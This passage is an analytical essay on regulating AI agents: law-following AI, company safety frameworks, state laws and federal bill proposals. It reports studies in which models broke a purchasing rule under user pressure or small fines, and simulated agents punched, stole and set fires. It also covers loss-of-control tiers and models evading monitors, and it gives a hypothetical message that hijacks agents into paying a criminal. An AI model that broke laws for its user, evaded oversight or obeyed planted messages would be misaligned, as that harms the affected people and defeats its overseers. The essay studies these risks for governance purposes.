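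Legislators can word a duty narrowly or broadly. Software can check at every step whether an agent follows a narrow rule, such as "no email to anyone but the customer concerned after opening a customer record, unless a person approves". A broad rule, such as "no disclosure of customer data", is closer to what legislators care about, but someone has to judge what each message means. It would make sense to write the broad prohibition into the statute and treat the narrow check as evidence that the company took care.

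Some designs track data. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes CaMeL, a system that uses the user's request to fix the order of steps and the flow of data, so that text the agent reads later can't change what it does. CaMeL provides provable security and completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, modestly fewer than the 84% completed by an agent without the defence.

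Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and two of the three work for Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine. They acknowledge several gaps. Nobody has yet matched the scores to real rates of violation, so Kyvvu treats them as measures of severity, not probabilities. Scores also combine across policies, so ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would have stopped. An agent that writes programs may bypass even this outside check, and a company that rents an agent may see only the agent's logs, after it has acted.

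### Agents built to obey the law

A policy engine enforces only the policies that somebody has written in code, and most law is written in ordinary prose. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the agent should read that prose itself. Today's models can find laws and reason about them with some reliability, so developers no longer have to translate each statute into code. The paper also argues that developers should build agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them.

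O'Keefe and colleagues fear the alternative, an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that treats breaking the law as one drawback to weigh among others. It would avoid crimes easily traced to its user and commit those it expected to get away with. They think there may be a market for such agents.

They want the law to place duties directly on agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. In the riskiest settings, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Their main example is government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. They are unsure when to require this proof elsewhere. They also don't insist that agents follow every law. They consider central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) most important, and an agent might sometimes be allowed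 to take an action that is only possibly illegal.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, develop a broader version that doesn't depend on new legal duties. A developer could build an agent to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to software. They note that SB 53 and RAISE already compare AI conduct with human conduct in defining catastrophic risk. Kolt and colleagues also suggest borrowing methods of legal interpretation and concepts such as an employee's limited authority. They call legal compliance a minimum for safe behaviour and say that it can't replace regulating the companies.

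The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise three days of discussion of the idea among more than forty scholars, without trying to state a consensus. The objections concern how an agent would interpret the law, whose law it would follow and what it would owe its user.

Statutes are often ambiguous, and judges disagree about them. Kolt and colleagues reply that the instructions AI companies write for their models are ambiguous too, and that lawyers have better tools for resolving ambiguity, such as precedent and established principles of interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent could consult a lawyer in hard cases. These are fair replies to anyone who prefers company instructions to law, but an agent has to act on its own reading straight away, without hearing both sides as a court does. Thousands of copies may also act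 on the same wrong reading.

Laws also conflict. A French company may use an agent on an American server to deal with a customer in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list places whose law might govern, including where the agent operates and where the server, developer, user and affected people are located. They suggest giving agents up-to-date legal databases for each jurisdiction and testing whether the agents choose the right law. A better database won't help if one country requires a disclosure that another forbids. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies.

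One objection to requiring agents to obey the law is that users may want an agent that is wholly on their side, as a good lawyer would be. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that O'Keefe and colleagues rely here on ordinary agency law, under which human agents must still obey the law when working for someone else. A company can't order its accountant to commit fraud, and it is hard to see why its software should have to follow such an order. A better objection is that the duty may be too strict. Kolt and colleagues accept that rigid compliance can be unjust or harmful, and that the law itself excuses some violations, for example in cases of necessity.

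In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum post by O'Keefe, a critic argued that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of an AI that follows the preferences of people in general, but an AI henchman follows those of its user, who may want the law broken.

Many offences also depend on intent, and Kolt and colleagues concede that concepts like this may not suit AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a legal duty makes sense for anything that can understand a law and try to comply with it. Even so, a prosecutor or regulator would need some test for what an agent "meant" to do.

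### Do agents keep to rules?

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve language models the job of purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. Its instructions mentioned a state environmental rule for purchases above $1,000. In its strictest wording, the rule required a supplier with a recognised environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule and the size and likelihood of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times.

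Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures need care, because a third of the combinations told the assistant that the rule was not mandatory. The results for individual wordings are more useful. Four of the twelve models show the range, in percentages of runs that complied:

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small and unlikely fine | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned |
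|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Ten of the twelve models always complied with a plain command. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven complied less often. Okamoto and colleagues compare this drop with a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance when the fine was large and likely.

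The neutral statement said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, so some of the drop may come from vagueness about what the rule required rather than from the missing command. Either way, a deployer who passes a legal duty on to an agent should state exactly what the agent must do.

Pressure from the user had a larger effect. When the wording was neutral, the fine small and the deadline urgent, no model complied in more than 9% of runs. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100%, but no other model got above 45%, so a sentence in the prompt is not enough to make an agent reliably follow the law.

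O'Keefe and colleagues have deeper design changes in mind, and there is some evidence that training can do more. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which extra training on documents about a model's intended behaviour cut a measure of harmful conduct from 54% to 7%.

Most of the violations in the purchasing experiment were easy to spot. In 96% of 6,743 cases, the assistant mentioned the rule before recommending an uncertified supplier. In the other 4%, nothing in the explanation would alert a reviewer. The experiment was limited to recommendations in short chats, with no long task to carry out, and most of the models were ones that companies can download and adapt, not the strongest available.

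Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied what happens when something outside the agents enforces the rules. In November 2026 they reported four studies, with 79 runs in total, of a simulated town with ten agents. All the agents ran on a Grok model, because a Grok population had been the most violent in Emergence World, the earlier simulation they rebuilt. The agents could work, talk and vote, and they could also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The second study compared four arrangements over five runs each:

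| Arrangement | Crimes in total |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 |
| Punishment after a report, with proof about as uncertain as in the Australian state of New South Wales | 267 |
| Punishment after a report, with proof from a signed record of every action | 260 |
| Software refuses the crime before it takes effect | 0 |

The zero follows from the design, since the software refused every call to the four crime tools. Agents rarely reported crimes in this study because they had to walk to the police station first, so the third study let them report from anywhere. The signed record then proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% under uncertain proof, and agents committed 118 crimes instead of 154. But punished agents typically offended again within one simulated hour.

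One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", so we can learn little from its record about how an ordinary agent would respond to a penalty. But judging from this case, punishing an agent seems pointless if its instructions stay the same. A legal duty placed on agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would still need penalties for the people who write those instructions.

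In some runs of the first study, agents could commit each type of crime up to a fixed number of times. This is a simple rule about paths, because the software counted earlier actions, and no run went over its limit. In one run, however, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, so a precise rule also has to cover substitutes.

The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the checks for everyone. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own side and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. When each organisation verified every action, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. So a law that relies on automatic checks should also specify who runs them.

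Hyland-Wood and colleagues have a stake in the result because all three helped design the system they tested, but they registered their plans in advance and published the code and data. They also acknowledge that the system can't determine what a permitted message means to the agent that reads it. It can show which tool an agent called and how often, but not whether the agent lied.

### Tying the checks to the law in force

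Blycha and colleagues want checks of this kind to draw on the law directly. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, a register would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Each agent would also carry "smart legal instruments", such as contracts that software can evaluate whenever the agent acts. A "legal context clause" in these instruments would bring in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply to that action at that moment.

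The aim is to close the "legal attribution gap". Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had validly given it the authority to act. If the complaints agent overpaid a refund, the shop, its customer and a court could all consult the same record of whose agent it was and which limits applied.

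The proposal works best for duties that are already precise. Software can check whether a refund is within a €200 limit and whether there is a confirmation. The legal context clause would pass "reasonable care" to the software, but a person or another AI model would still have to interpret the phrase, and the model could also get it wrong. Blycha and colleagues list drafting as one limit of their design and agents that stay outside the system as another. They have not yet tested the design in practice.

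## Safety frameworks that developers must publish and file

Legislators have mostly required developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a safety framework, while letting each developer decide what it contains. The framework describes how the developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine call on developers to write a framework, assess the risks, reduce them and publish the framework.

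Lawmakers took the idea of safety frameworks from the companies. Anthropic (2026) says that it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months. The laws made such documents mandatory, but companies still write their own.

### What the three states require

California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models from theft. Two of the ten are directly relevant to agents. The developer must explain how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk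 from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 prescribes these topics but lets the developer decide how to address them. It does not specify any thresholds or safeguards, or when a developer must hold a model back. New York's list of topics is the same, but the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That wording could matter in court because it gives the attorney general grounds to call a thin document non-compliant. New York can also add detail later because the Act gives rulemaking power to a new state office, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

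Illinois has gone furthest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's ten topics and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no US state AI law had required before. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes on the Illinois bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

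| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who receives summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts |
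| Disclosure statement (owners, addresses, contacts) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

In all three states, developers must publish the framework on their websites, and no official has to approve it first. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

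Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Most developers already publish a "system card" with a new model, and the report can form part of it.

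This report is due only when a developer makes the model available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a powerful agent for its own research for a year without publishing anything about the model. The state would receive only the periodic summaries, which are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

### When a developer breaks its framework

Under all three laws, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework. In Illinois, skipping the audit is also a violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish truthful reports, but the penalty clauses name only large developers.

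Suppose a developer's framework promises that an automatic monitor will watch every agent working on the company's internal systems. One team switches the monitor off for a week to speed up a job. The company has now failed to comply with its framework, even if the agents did nothing wrong. If it knows about the gap and still writes in its next report that it monitored every agent, it has also made a false statement. (A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.)

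If the framework had promised to monitor internal agents "where appropriate", the same week without a monitor would be very hard to call a violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write loosely, because a vague promise carries much less risk of penalties than a precise one. Legislators who want precise promises have to require them, as New York has begun to do with the words "in detail".

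### The EU Code and its model reports

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the requirement for a safety framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

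Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. The first three roughly match the American definition of catastrophic risk. Manipulation, such as a campaign to sway an election, has no counterpart in the state laws.

The main difference from the American laws is what the regulator sees. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the framework itself, in principle unredacted, within five business days of the provider confirming it. It also gets a separate Safety and Security Model Report for each model by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days to submit the model report if it sends an interim one.

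The public may see much less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its California framework and the "publicly available summary" of its European one.

A developer has to justify a model's release in its model report. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It will update the report if something materially undermines the reasoning, such as further training, a serious incident, or a new use or integration into OpenAI's own systems that raises the risk. The last trigger suits agents well, but it covers OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI may never learn that a customer has given the model new tools.

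### What OpenAI commits to

OpenAI published the framework in May 2026. It grades loss of control in three tiers, based on both how well a model works alone and how well it can hide what it is doing.

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
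| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and runs alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI systems improving themselves. The framework does not settle whether a model belongs in tier 2 if it matches an expert at building software but has not shown that it can fool a monitor. Tier 3 is even harder to identify, because the sign that a model has reached it is that the tests for it have stopped working. OpenAI has partly addressed this by treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

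OpenAI's framework also doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds enough protection, but it doesn't publish a measure of acceptable risk. It bases the decision on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

For internal use, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the risk of a model circumventing oversight. It covers models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses only internally. SB 53 more broadly requires developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives circumvention as one example. OpenAI may well handle the other risks in its Preparedness Framework, an older policy it still maintains, but it has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53.

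For monitoring, OpenAI lists automated detection, human review and investigations after release. Inside the company, it runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default, and watches for unusual activity. It gives no figures for how much agent activity its monitoring covers or how often it misses something.

### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic also keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and designates it for SB 53. Anthropic says this framework covers cyber offence, weapons, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control, sets out tiers for a model's abilities, and describes the safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further than the law or differ from it.

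Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain how its models might cause harm, what safeguards are active and how large the overall risk is. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals. For example, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

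Anthropic's work on loss of control shows how much judgement these documents involve. One threshold in its policy was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised at the time of the previous model.

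When a company keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary policy, it can decide which promises go in each. The state laws punish a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", which in practice means the document it has given that name. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is much harder to enforce.

### What an outsider could verify

| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
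|---|---|
| OpenAI: publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Mostly, though OpenAI decides which changes are material |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes, from the dates |
| Anthropic: have outside experts review Risk Reports in certain circumstances | Yes, once a review is due, because the review is public |
| OpenAI: consider every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report | No, because a decision against updating leaves no public trace |
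| OpenAI: withhold a model if its remaining risk is unacceptable | No, without a published measure of acceptable risk |
| OpenAI: run models in sandboxes with restricted connections | Only with access to OpenAI's systems |

Most of the commitments that outsiders can check are about publishing, while only people inside the company can see whether it keeps those that would restrain an agent, such as using sandboxes and monitors. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general. In the example of the disabled monitor, the state would probably find out only through such a report.

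From 2028, Illinois's auditors will have access to the unredacted documents and other materials they reasonably need. They may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make their fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit should catch the disabled monitor. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and has no mandate to replace a threshold that is too high.

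### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

Anthropic's policy used to require stricter safeguards once a model crossed a set level of ability. The company had to have them in place before it trained or launched further models. If they weren't ready, it had to pause, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

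Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had not acted as it had hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

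Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. In the new version, it separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The roadmap's goals are public but are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

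The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most under these conditions, when tests are uncertain, competition is strong and no government will step in. Every company is already free to pause without making a promise. If uncertain tests mean a developer can no longer show that a model is safe, that is also a reason for more caution.

Critics had seen signs of this earlier. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its first promises, about the safety level ASL-4. Anthropic's page of past versions did not highlight the change, which readers had to find in a marked-up PDF. That same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time.

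Anthropic's reasons are serious, and announcing that it could not keep a promise was better than redefining the promise until it meant nothing. But the critics are right that a commitment can't replace a legal limit if the company can drop it when circumstances make it burdensome.

SB 53 would not have prevented the change. In December 2025 Anthropic had written that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it openly abandoned one in its voluntary policy. Even if the commitment had been in the framework SB 53 requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. No one has to accept the justification. A developer could therefore weaken its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Legislators could easily close this gap by requiring publication before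 a change takes effect.

Gardhouse and colleagues similarly worry that in the EU, providers' discretion and industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents. The AI Office can at least read the full framework and question it.

### The case for letting developers write the rules

The best argument for self-written frameworks is that developers can revise them faster than legislatures can pass laws. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and a statute with detailed safeguards from that year would have been of little use for agents that browse the web and run code. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, the last of them *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect a year and a half later.

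Frequent revision can also correct mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Outsiders can criticise the company for relaxing a deadline after missing it, but only because Anthropic had written down the deadline and disclosed the miss.

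A written record also lets prosecutors compare a developer's claims with the facts. The ban on false statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it can apply to claims about a voluntary policy. If a company falsely announces that it has tested a model for sabotage, the attorney general can act without proving that anyone was harmed. The ban does not stop a company from changing its mind, because a sincere promise doesn't become a false statement when the company withdraws it.

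Frameworks are a reasonable tool for questions on which knowledge changes quickly, such as how to test a model for deception, but a poor one for limits that must hold even when they go against the developer's interests. If legislators want a developer to stop at a certain point, they have to write that point into the statute or give someone outside the company the power to decide.

### What agent companies disclose

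Frameworks also cover only part of the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 deployed agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the index describes the market before SB 53 took effect.

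Staufer and colleagues rated 13 of the agents as highly autonomous, but found safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made those four agents. The framework laws therefore place the most demands on companies that already disclosed the most, and don't cover those that only build agents on other companies' models.

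## What developers have proposed to legislators, and who may block a release

The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave it to the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said publicly that this was no longer enough, and each published a plan for a federal law. Both want outsiders to test the most capable models. If a model does badly, OpenAI would still let the developer release it, while Anthropic would give the government some power to block the release. Anthropic proposed much less of that power in October than in June.

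### OpenAI's test that nobody has to pass

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, comments on it clause by clause for the Institute for Security + Technology, a US think tank. Under the blueprint, Congress would write the core provisions shared by the three state laws into federal law, then override the state versions. Developers would have to evaluate their models for several risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. They would also have to publish the results and hire an independent auditor every year.

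The main addition to the state laws is a compulsory government test. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with the companies. The developer could release the model whatever the results, and could release it without results if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that CAISI's staffing therefore limits how strong the requirement is.

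Testing still has some use when the tester cannot block a release. A developer that released a model after CAISI had warned of a specific danger would struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The blueprint includes liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that followed the rules. But Khan notes that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

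She also has the more basic objection that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its clauses depend. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies CAISI will be measuring. Khan thinks the government could instead acquire the skills and model access to do the assessments itself. With only about five frontier labs to assess, this might be faster and more independent than creating an industry of private assessors.

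In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which calls for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. It also calls for shared standards for when development should slow or stop. This goes beyond the June blueprint, but Lehane does not say who would apply the standards to a company that disagreed.

Lehane also endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed, including some that OpenAI had declined to support. One of the four, SB 813, would set up a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks. Another, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. OpenAI would still prefer Congress to set these standards.

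### What Anthropic asked for in June

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computation threshold is a tenth of California's. The spending test would also cover start-ups with little revenue.

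Within six months of the law's enactment, each of these companies would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. Each company would publish a report on its risks at least every six months. The evaluator would get the unredacted report, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions, and would then publish a review. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, the evaluator could say that a company had followed its own framework and still underestimated the danger.

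Whoever pays the evaluator may influence the result. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests funding evaluators through the government or a common industry fund, so that none depends on a single developer. An agency could also rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

On blocking, Anthropic offers options and says there is much room for debate. In the main option, a government agency could act if it found one of four failings:

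- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court for each of these. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary measure, which would lapse unless a court upheld it.

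The government could block a release over three of the four failings without proving that a model is dangerous. A company that skipped its evaluation could lose the right to release its next model for that reason alone, so it would have to produce the evidence before the government had to argue about it. Another of Anthropic's suggested safeguards weakens the proposal by preventing the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to wait if its experts saw a danger that the evaluator had missed.

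### What changed in the draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in its June framework. On blocking, however, the bill is much narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe a procedure that would go roughly like this:

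1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department examines a developer's model. The developer may pay for this, provided the fee does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to Commerce within 72 hours.
3. Commerce petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case that the model is dangerous.
4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

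Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

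Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces a reply by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He thinks courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial, but not a standard so high that nobody uses the power. He promised clearer wording on what states could still do, including setting standards for evaluators.

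Mowshowitz answers that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He notes that even in workplace safety, a court can issue a temporary order before notifying the other side. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down before arguing the case.

He is right about the order of events, at least where delay could be catastrophic. A mistaken release is harder to reverse than a mistaken block, particularly if the developer has published the model for anyone to download. A block costs the developer some weeks of sales, which can be a lot of money, but a court can lift it. Anthropic had already described a reasonable compromise in June, the temporary measure that lapses without a court's approval.

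| | OpenAI: blueprint (June) and article (September) | Anthropic: framework (June) | Anthropic: draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | A "handful" of frontier labs, with no numerical threshold | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Frontier developers |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment, recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | For blocking: biological weapons, escape from the developer's control, cyberattacks |
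| Who tests | The developer and CAISI; private auditors check compliance | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government body | Independent evaluators, who certify themselves |
| Who pays the tester | Developers hire the auditors | Government or a pooled industry fund, as options | The developer may pay |
| Who may stop a release | Nobody, as a result of the test | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
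| On what finding | None | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the bill's threshold |

### A billion dollars in small amounts

The draft bill's threshold is a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Cimino says Anthropic took the threshold directly from California law.

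Suppose thousands of online shops run their complaints agents on the same model and together handle 10 million complaints a day. In one complaint out of 1,000, the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer loses $50. The total loss is

10,000,000 × 0.001 × $50 = $500,000 a day,

or about $180 million a year. It passes $1 billion after five and a half years.

Commerce could not block the model even then. Refusing refunds is neither a weapon nor a cyberattack, and the agent has not escaped anyone's control. No disaster is imminent either, because the damage grows steadily by half a million dollars a day. And if the bill follows California in counting only the damage from a single incident, each of the 10,000 wrong refusals a day is a separate incident, so their damage would not be added together.

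The same applies to injuries. An agent that sorts hospital referrals might put one seriously ill patient at the back of the queue in each of 60 hospitals, harming more than 50 people but not in one incident.

The result changes if the failures happen together. Suppose a criminal discovers a message that makes every copy of the complaints agent pay money into the criminal's account. By using it on 50,000 shops in one night and taking $25,000 from each, the criminal would steal $1.25 billion. This looks like a single cyberattack above the threshold, although the loss at each shop is modest. An evaluator might find and report the weakness in advance. But to get a court order, Commerce would also have to show that the danger was imminent, and testing a model can't show when someone will attack. A legislator who wanted Commerce to be able to act before an attack would do better to require proof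 of a serious, unaddressed weakness than proof of an imminent disaster.

Leaving the wrong refunds out is reasonable because withdrawing a model from thousands of businesses over them would do more harm than good, and consumer law is a better fit. Cimino points out that the threshold does not excuse companies from liability or limit the government's other tools.

Khan finds OpenAI's blueprint similarly narrow because it omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She calls the focus on catastrophe defensible but also convenient, because the omitted harms are the ones that impose continuing costs on a company selling AI products. Other harms fall between these and catastrophe. Mowshowitz agrees with critics that the threshold is too high and mentions the Hugging Face hacking case of July 2026. Breaking into one company is much more serious than refusing a refund, but the damage could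 easily stay far below $1 billion.

### What the proposals ask about agents

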